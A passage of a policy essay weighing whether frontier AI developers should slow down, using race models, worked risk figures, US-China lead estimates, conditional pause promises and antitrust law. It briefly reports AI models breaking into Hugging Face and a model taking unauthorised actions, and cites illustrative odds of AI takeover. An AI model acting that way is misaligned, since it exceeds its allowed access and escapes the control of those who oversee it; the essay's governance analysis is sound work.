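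Who is surveyed can change the result far more than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the first extinction question to people attending an event at Harvard. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in 2023. The gap can't be attributed to any one cause, because the audience had chosen to attend, the question added a condition about AI development being "unimpeded", and more than two years of progress had passed.

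Specialists in existential risk also give high estimates. In February 2026, 59 people attending an invitation-only meeting on the subject gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. The organisers asked where the field should put its resources, not how fast AI should advance. Respondents most wanted extra effort on the danger of people using AI to seize power, and leaned slightly towards less effort on misaligned AI. One respondent objected that a slowdown or pause should have been its own category.

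No poll of frontier developers' staff seems to have asked for both a risk estimate and a preferred speed, and the July 2026 staff letter collected signatures, not probabilities. Forecasting studies don't provide this information either. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how far AI might speed up its own development and what would follow, but not what they would like to happen.

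Respondents to the questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) estimate the likelihood of extinction from AI in the next decade or two, then choose whether "we" should accelerate, maintain the current rate, slow down or pause indefinitely. But the questions don't specify who "we" are or whether rivals would slow too. With the same beliefs, Ben could answer "slow down" if he imagined every developer doing it and "maintain the current rate" if he imagined only the careful developer slowing down.

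## Who would build the technology instead

Ben opposes the slowdown because he expects a careless rival to overtake the careful developer. Amodei used a version of this replacement argument in September 2026, when he wrote that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

The argument rests on three claims:

- If this developer slows or stops, someone else will build the same system soon anyway.
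- That other developer, the counterfactual developer, would be less careful.
- A careful developer at or near the front therefore lowers the total risk.

The last claim doesn't follow automatically from the other two, because a careful company that joins the race may also make everyone go faster.

### Whether someone else would build it soon

The argument that someone else would build the technology is hard to dispute when applied to a single American company. Several competitors train models at about the same level, so if Anthropic closed tomorrow, the next big advance would probably come only a little later. But it would come from another American company, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI. Competition with China is therefore a reason for American companies as a group not to slow down by more than their lead, but a much weaker reason for any particular company to build the technology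 itself.

If the whole United States slowed down, China would be the replacement, but it is less certain that it would build the technology instead. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan said Chinese policymakers aren't trying to achieve AGI. He said they want AI to improve manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research and government services, and the military has its own uses for it. If that is right, and China would not push towards superintelligence without an American competitor to follow, an American halt could delay superintelligence by much longer than the current US lead over China.

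However, Chinese companies may be more ambitious than their government, and the government could change its mind. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, is an earlier case for keeping an American lead. It predicts that the Chinese Communist Party will have a clear path to competing once the party "wakes up to AGI".

### How careless the rival has to be

Ben puts the rival's risk at 30%. Suppose he isn't sure of that figure, and call it r. He still expects the slowdown to cut the careful developer's chance of being first from 70% to 30%, and its risk from 20% to 15%. The total risk is then

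- at the current speed: 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × r
- after the slowdown: 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × r

The two are equal when r is 23.75%. Below that, slowing down is better, even though Ben thinks the rival will probably win.

| Rival's risk | Total at the current speed | Total after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 18.5% |
| 23.75% | 21.1% | 21.1% |
| 30% | 23% | 25.5% |
| 40% | 26% | 32.5% |

So Ben could change sides just by deciding that the rival's risk was 23% instead of 30%, without changing his mind about alignment, the race or the value of a year's work. Nobody can measure risk that precisely. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that METR's published risk report on frontier developers contains no numerical risk estimates, even though METR had access to internal information.

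The threshold also depends on Ben's other beliefs. If the year removed 10 points of the careful developer's risk instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 27.5%. If the careful developer still had a 50% chance of being first, the threshold would rise to 32.5%, and Ben's estimate of the rival's risk would no longer justify racing.

Between American companies, the difference in risk could easily be too small for the argument to work. Amodei wrote in September that less severe incidents similar to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He sees a bigger difference between American and Chinese projects. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his prediction that Chinese projects will "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Others think this is too confident. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in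 the newsletter ChinAI, compares the company's beliefs about China to religious dogma and accuses it of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

A rival may also be careless because it is behind in the race rather than because of its character. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simplified race game in which participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. They also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. The players had much less at stake than companies or governments, but if AI developers behave the same way, a rival that got ahead might become more careful. Suppose Ben's rival would carry a 30% risk while behind and a 26% risk once comfortably ahead. The total risk after the slowdown would then be 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 26%, or 22.7%, slightly lower than the present 23%.

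### How a race changes everyone's caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the standard formal treatment, models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, builds the AI. The result is a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

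A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0, teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own precautions.

The simplest case is the one where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the cut brings a gain of εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, because the extra danger only matters to the team if it wins, and it has a 1 in n chance of that. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

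s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en)

as long as μ is smaller than en. Above that, every team chooses complete safety. Adding teams makes things worse because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own cuts.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1, that is, when the range of capability is twice as wide as the advantage a team could get by dropping all its precautions:

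| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Making capabilities public makes the race more dangerous here, because the leader knows how close the second team is and takes fewer precautions the smaller the gap. Teams that know nothing cannot react to a close race. This result is about knowledge of capabilities, so it isn't an argument against letting inspectors check precautions. Halving the enmity between teams cuts the 60% in the table to 20%.

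Adding teams raises the danger except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then lower the danger, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The model partly supports the replacement argument. *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that every month of lead matters for safety and that a tight race is the most dangerous kind, and the model's results are consistent with both claims. But no team in the model is careful by nature, so a well-meaning company that joins the race is one more team, and in most cases it raises the risk. To conclude that its entry helps, one has to assume that it would take more precautions than competition rewards.

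The model also leaves out time. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that each team in the model chooses only once and can't observe the others and respond. Safety doesn't improve over time either, so the model can't show what a slowdown would achieve.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how long the race takes. In his main example, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, compared with 69 months under the common rule that best serves their joint interests. Gan took the 18 months as an assumption from an AI Futures Project scenario and fitted the strength of the competition to match it, so the mechanism is more informative than the figures. Each company gets the full benefit of improving its own chance at the prize but counts only its own share of the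 danger that its speed adds, and each races harder when there are more companies. If one company slows down in this model, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

In some models, fear of disaster cannot stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe is equally bad for every player whether they wait or act, so it doesn't affect any player's decision, however large it is. That result depends on the danger being the same in both cases, and Ana and Ben both think that waiting changes it. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, firms facing a high enough risk would rather stop, provided their rivals stop too.

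### Whether a careful leader makes others safer

If joining a race usually adds danger, a careful company needs a way to offset it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic's founders expected to do this through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Competitors can adopt the safety techniques that a careful company publishes. They copy its responsible practices because those practices attract talented staff. Its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry.

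His main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He denies that a race to the top means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and outsiders can't easily check it. Events in September fit the theory. Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says encouraged similar steps across the industry. But the Hugging Face breach might have led to the same result without Anthropic's example. The accord sets no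 limit on speed, as Gan points out, and in his model it would not slow the race. Companies may be more willing to copy a competitor's audits than its decision to slow down.

Amodei admits a "real tension" in the strategy. A company influences other companies more if it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the strategy still partly works for a company that isn't leading.

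Ana and Ben's figures show how the two effects compare. Suppose the careful developer's example persuades the rival to adopt better practices, which lowers the rival's risk from 30% to 25%. The rival has a 30% chance of being first, so the total risk falls by 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 points. But suppose the careful developer's presence also speeds up the whole field, which adds 2 points to the risk whoever wins. The net effect is a rise of 0.5 points. The good example helps only if the rival wins, so if the rival had a 70% chance of being first, the same improvement in its practices would lower the total risk by 3.5 points. A careful company might therefore do the most good somewhere behind the leader, provided others still copied it.

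Racing can also make safety work less useful. Much of this work tests whether a model is becoming too dangerous to keep developing, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that these tests help only if the developer is willing to hold back when they show a problem. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety research. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

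Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That promise doesn't follow from the replacement argument alone, which implies that a careful company should continue a very dangerous project as long as its replacement would be worse.

### How far ahead of China the United States is

American companies' lead partly determines how long they could slow down without being overtaken. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the lead at six to nine months. The AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months, and Chan says "several months or more".

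All of these describe the gap while both sides are moving at full speed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap to estimate is the one that would exist if the United States slowed. Some Chinese capability comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and some comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If American models stopped improving, there would be less to distil or steal.

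The AI Futures Project expects that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States completely halted AI development. If the US lead is six months, this estimate implies that Chinese progress would slow to about half its present speed.

The American lead in computing power is much larger. Wang puts it at about seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one. Parrack (2026) uses nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, and argues that this lead is America's real advantage. In his version of pacing, companies might cap the computing power used for research but would continue to deploy AI.

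The national ratio overstates any single American company's advantage, because American computing power is spread over more companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, so he estimates that the American laboratory's research would be about 1.9 times faster if both had equally capable AI. At that rate, quadrupling computing power would roughly double research speed. The American laboratory could then match its counterpart's speed with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security or customers.

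Parrack thinks deployment matters too. If American and Chinese AI were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers. If China put half its computing power into research and one American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much computing power left for deployment as China. If four American laboratories each matched it, the ratio would fall to 14.

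He also doubts that pacing development would slow it much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays. Slower development would also give American companies time to improve their security. If China stole a finished model, the United States could lose any lead immediately.

One of Parrack's three objections to his own case is that China might pool its computing power in a single project while the United States could not. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats pooling as more important than the national totals, and says China probably has enough chips to match training runs that use 100,000 chips, and perhaps several times that. If the leading Chinese laboratory now has 40% of the country's computing power, pooling all of it would cut the leading American laboratory's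 advantage in computing power, on Parrack's figures, from a factor of 3.5 to 1.4, and its speed advantage from 1.9 to about 1.2. But CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, which would make pooling a less reliable way to keep up.

Another objection is that American export controls on AI chips might fail while the United States was going slowly. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) credits the controls with substantially slowing China's progress, although it says they affect the whole Chinese industry more than any individual training run. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that export controls alone will largely fail, partly because of smuggling and partly because AI capability no longer depends so heavily on having the best hardware. If the point about hardware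 is right, it weakens Parrack's argument even if the controls hold, because a nine-to-one advantage in computing power would be worth less.

The remaining objection is that the United States could lose its lead by accident and fail to recover it. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, who fears this. During the Cold War, the United States could close a gap in missiles by building more of them. With recursive self-improvement, a country that falls behind may never catch up. But recursive self-improvement should also help the United States while it is ahead, and more computing power could help it recover. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The government would have to notice in time, which would be difficult if a Chinese developer kept its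 best models secret.

### Whether the lead is long enough

Even if Parrack is right that the United States has room to slow down, the time gained might not be enough to make AI safe. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project takes him to mean that a slowdown within the United States might achieve this. Lifland disagrees because he thinks very low risk requires many years of slower development, far more than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China.

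In an illustration from August, the AI Futures Project supposed that AI would have a 75% chance of taking over if development went at full speed, and about a 40% chance if the United States regulated it strictly but stayed ahead of China. These figures are examples rather than forecasts, but they show how someone can believe an American slowdown would help enormously and still consider the remaining risk far too high.

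Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would want the United States to resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". He and Amodei both think competition from China limits how far the United States can slow down without a deal. They disagree about how much safety work the United States can do within that limit, and about whether to pause before knowing what China will do.

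Others oppose even a limited slowdown. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, describes two ways to win: reach superintelligence first, or supply the open models that everyone else builds on. He thinks that Amodei's plan threatens both and that China already leads in open models. People downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. Those downloads are evidence of commercial and political influence, but weak evidence of which country is closer to superintelligence. Whoever reaches superintelligence first also wins only if they can control it.

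Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a Chinese lead would be decisive. A country can be ahead on benchmarks and behind in robotics, manufacturing or energy, and even with a better model it needs factories, minerals and trained engineers to build drones. He wants people who warn of a Chinese lead to say which capability they mean, how long the advantage would last and what China could do with it. He also warns that a very large American lead could be dangerous. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it succeeded.

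Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it will obey Beijing. This is less persuasive, because Amodei says in the quoted passage that Chinese projects will run alignment risks, and then adds that they could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks".

Because of that second danger, the replacement argument can hold even if the rival is no more careless. Suppose Ben's rival is as careful as the careful developer, with a 20% risk of misalignment, but its victory would also bring 5 points of loss from military domination. The total of 25 points is above the 23.75 threshold, so Ben would still oppose the slowdown. If Bauschard is right that a Chinese lead wouldn't be decisive, those 5 points shrink, and Ben has to show that the rival is more careless.

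## Promises to slow down if rivals do the same

Ben would support the slowdown if the rival slowed too, because the careful developer would then keep its lead. So he could favour a conditional slowdown, which depends on rivals verifiably joining in, and still oppose one developer slowing alone.

When a developer promises to slow down if its rivals do the same, it already thinks slowing down would be worthwhile and is waiting for them to join. This promise is easy to confuse with a promise to slow down if evidence of danger appears, which applies whatever rivals do. A developer that makes the latter promise may be happy with its current speed until something goes wrong.

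OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in summer 2026 in response to danger, and neither made its pause depend on a rival stopping too. OpenAI stopped training after its models broke into Hugging Face. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

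A promise based on evidence must also specify who has to prove what. A developer that promises to stop only after an incident keeps training while the evidence is unclear, but one that must show its safeguards work before going further has to stop. Two people who both put the risk at 20% could disagree about speed just because they favor different rules.

### Two games

In July, Axios described AI labs as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do. They might instead be in an assurance game, in which each would prefer to slow down if it were sure the others would too.

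Suppose there are two similar companies. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both slow down, 20% if only one races and 30% if both race. Count each percentage point of risk as one point of loss to each company. A company that slows while its rival races loses another 15 points by falling behind, and a company that races while its rival slows gains 15 points by pulling ahead. Each company's total loss is then:

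| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 10 | 35 |
| Company races | 5 | 30 |

Racing leaves each company 5 points better off whatever the other does. Both therefore race and lose 30 points each, although they would lose only 10 each if both slowed down.

Now suppose that pulling ahead is worth only 5 points. One number changes:

| Assurance game | Rival slows | Rival races |
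|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 10 | 35 |
| Company races | 15 | 30 |

The company now does best by matching its rival. The risk of catastrophe and the harm from falling behind are the same in both tables, but the company values winning less in the assurance game. There, it races only because it fears being left behind, while in the prisoner's dilemma it also races for the gains from winning.

Verification helps directly in the assurance game. If q is the chance that the rival slows, the company loses 35 − 25q points on average by slowing and 30 − 15q by racing, so slowing is better when q is above 50%. A company that thinks its rival is 40% likely to slow will race. If inspectors can raise that confidence to 90%, the company will slow down without being threatened.

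In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that races expects to lose 30 − 25q points, where q is the chance that its rival slows. That is always 5 points less than it would lose by slowing, so even with proof that the rival has slowed, the company does better by pulling ahead. Inspections help only if cheaters are penalized. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty must be more than 10 points to outweigh the 5-point advantage of racing.

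The penalty could be a fine or retaliation. Once the rival discovers the cheating and goes back to racing, the cheater's loss rises from 5 points to 30. But retaliation has to come in time, and with recursive self-improvement, a few months of secret work might produce a permanent lead.

The two companies may also differ in how much they value pulling ahead. If the rival values it at 15 points, it will race whatever the other company does, and a company that values it at only 5 will have to race too. Accurate inspections would not prevent this, because they would only confirm that the rival is racing.

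It is hard to tell from past behaviour which game the companies are in. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) says this was because none could be confident the others would follow, which fits an assurance game. But the companies would also have refused to pause if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, or if they agreed with Amodei that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little.

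### What the companies have promised and done

Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic promised or did in 2026 did not depend on rivals:

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Promise or action | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic | Expects it would slow down or pause | Others at or near the frontier verifiably do the same |
| July | OpenAI | Paused training | A security breach |
| Summer | Anthropic | Paused some training for several weeks | Two incidents |
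| September | Anthropic | Committed to embedded outside evaluators | None |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | None |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next training run | None |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control | No way to build it that keeps humans in control |

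The June statement is the only entry in the table that describes a conditional slowdown. Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", which is a prediction rather than a commitment. The statement also assumed a verification system that doesn't exist yet. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check one another. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips and data they need have many other uses. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify an agreement, but adds that such systems took decades to build.

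OpenAI looked to government to set the rules. On 2 June it published a blueprint for how the United States should govern the most capable AI systems. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision. In July, according to Axios, Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" against its new abilities, which is a reason to slow down even if alignment is easy.

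In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He considers the evaluators key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Evaluators at every company might be nearly enough if the companies are in an assurance game, but if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, the limits on speed would need penalties. Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support in either case.

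His November essay describes a law that could supply those penalties. Its five principles are risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Under the pacing principle, the government could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

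Anthropic's own wait of 14 days is much shorter. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's defence that even a short wait gives people more time to study a new model and prevents it from immediately starting work on the next one. Reece agrees that the wait would limit the runaway part of the process. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the 14-day wait is like slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

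Lifland estimates that if developers applied the 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait over the same period would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. The estimated delays are also much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly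 reduce the risk.

Anthropic's delayed training run shows that a slowdown can set a company back against its rivals without slowing AI much. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, mainly to protect the finished model from theft and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's other research continues, and Lifland's model predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he considers a slight underestimate.

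Anthropic has accepted 14 days alone but wants the law to require 60 to 90. The difference gives a rough idea of how much its preferred speed depends on its competitors, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic should do more alone.

### Agreeing on what to measure

A conditional slowdown can work only if each company knows what counts as slowing. On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. These would limit how much smarter than people AI could become and require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the two as saying that every frontier laboratory should be willing to commit to never building superintelligence if the alternative is surrendering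 human control.

OpenAI's proposal limits how capable AI becomes, while Amodei's waiting period limits how fast it improves. A developer could move at full speed until it reached OpenAI's limit, whereas a waiting period would let it reach any level of capability given enough time. OpenAI's limits could also loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks these limits amount to no limits.

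OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November, Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this measure and not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He published OpenAI's own figures, though *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him saying that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

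In Anthropic's reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss alone as a limit. Kaplan argued that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Developers could also game the measure, and a limit on loss would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning. If Kaplan is right, a rival's models could keep improving quickly even as inspectors truthfully reported that it had stayed within the limit.

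Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three other measures: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies coordinate on pacing. These measures are closer to what a waiting period is meant to control, but harder for an outsider to check.

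METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows some of the difficulty. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A rival deciding whether to slow down would have to trust METR's judgement, because the details that would let it judge for itself might also help it catch up.

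### Antitrust law

American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade, might forbid a deal even between companies that trusted each other and agreed on a measure. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could see a coordinated pause that way, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

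The legal risk depends on how the pause works. Felstead applies the law to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and others building similar models pause. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low because there is no agreement. If they all sign a single contract to pause, the risk is high. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. The commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause effective are also good evidence that the companies have an agreement.

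Safety may not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, reasoning that antitrust law assumes competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an argument about catastrophic AI risks, but a company could still face years of litigation and have to pay triple damages.

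According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, soon after that month's calls for a slowdown, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement. On Felstead's analysis, separate statements that bind nobody should carry little risk, so the case will be hard to win unless the subscribers can show that the companies agreed on something. The lawsuit could still make executives more reluctant to discuss details.

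Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. They may both be right about different kinds of cooperation. A company doesn't need a waiver to pause after its own security breach, or to adopt a limit it would keep whatever others did. But it may well need one to negotiate a slowdown that starts only when its competitors sign. Pachocki's suggestion that laboratories each adopt the same limits independently looks legally safer than a contract, but a court might still ask whether they had reached an understanding.

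Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by saying which kinds of safety cooperation they would tolerate. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, because companies that stop when the law requires it are not conspiring. A law such as the one Amodei proposes would also create the penalties needed to escape a prisoner's dilemma, though an American law would not bind Chinese developers.

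### Whether a conditional promise means anything

A conditional promise to slow down can cost a company almost nothing. Suppose slowing down would cost the company $10 billion, but it thinks there is only a 2% chance that its rivals will meet the condition. The promise's expected cost is then $200 million, which might be less than the value of looking responsible. If governments eventually force everyone to slow down, the company will have to comply whether or not it made the promise.

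Critics suspected something like this in June. Outlook Business quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accusing Anthropic of choosing to "race ahead anyway" after warning that recursive self-improvement could end humanity. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

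A company that races in the meantime may still be sincere about its promise. In the assurance game, a company that would much prefer a joint slowdown still races until it trusts its rival. But a company in the prisoner's dilemma above could make the same promise, so we can't tell from the promise which game it is in. It loses 10 points if both slow and 30 if both race, so it would also welcome a deal that neither side could secretly break. Only a company that preferred an open race to a joint slowdown would have a reason to refuse, and even that company could safely promise if it expected its rivals not to slow down.

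Better evidence comes from what a company does to make the condition easier to meet, and what it gives up beforehand. In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a demanding test, quoted in Willison (2026). The laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier research but let everyone else have access. Howard thinks the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", but other laboratories could use the model to build a better one. He also thinks Anthropic was doing the opposite of what he proposed. Howard doesn't want AI to slow down, and offered the test as a challenge to people who say they do.

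Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step toward Howard's test. Letting evaluators in and delaying a training run are more informative than the June statement, because Anthropic gives something up whether or not anyone follows. OpenAI also gave something up when it published its perplexity figures. Investors don't seem to have thought Anthropic's sacrifices were large. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced them, though one day's price is weak evidence of how much a policy hurts a company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges the company's wider record to be mixed, because it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

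A more informative promise would name the rivals, the size of the slowdown and the auditor whose report would trigger it, so that outsiders could tell when the company had to act. Anthropic's June statement specifies none of these. But competitors who exchanged promises that precise would also give a court much of the evidence it needed to find an illegal agreement.

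## The case for and against one developer stopping alone

In autumn 2026, several writers who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe argued publicly about whether a developer should stop first and hope its rivals follow.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September had already brought the question to a large audience. Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) describes how Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building. Amodei and Coxon seem to have disagreed less about the danger than about what a company should do about it.

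### Alexander's argument

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposes a strategy he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Its supporters, as he describes them, think a safety-minded company must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. They also think worried employees should quit, including alignment researchers and people who believe their company is better than its competitors, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI without waiting for others. He says they have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

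His case against this has five steps:

1. The best outcome is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. People could use it to solve alignment or enhance human intelligence, or could strengthen the pause until it was able to last indefinitely. He calls this Plan A.
2. Governments may fail to agree on one in time.
3. The best fallback is then Plan C. The most safety-minded companies agree to pause among themselves for as long as their joint lead over everyone else lasts. They spend that time on alignment and release their system at the last moment before a careless competitor would overtake them.
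4. Plan C needs those companies to be well ahead, to have good alignment teams and to be willing to use up their lead when the time comes.
5. Companies that stop now, and people who leave them, give up these advantages in exchange for little or no extra chance of a global pause.

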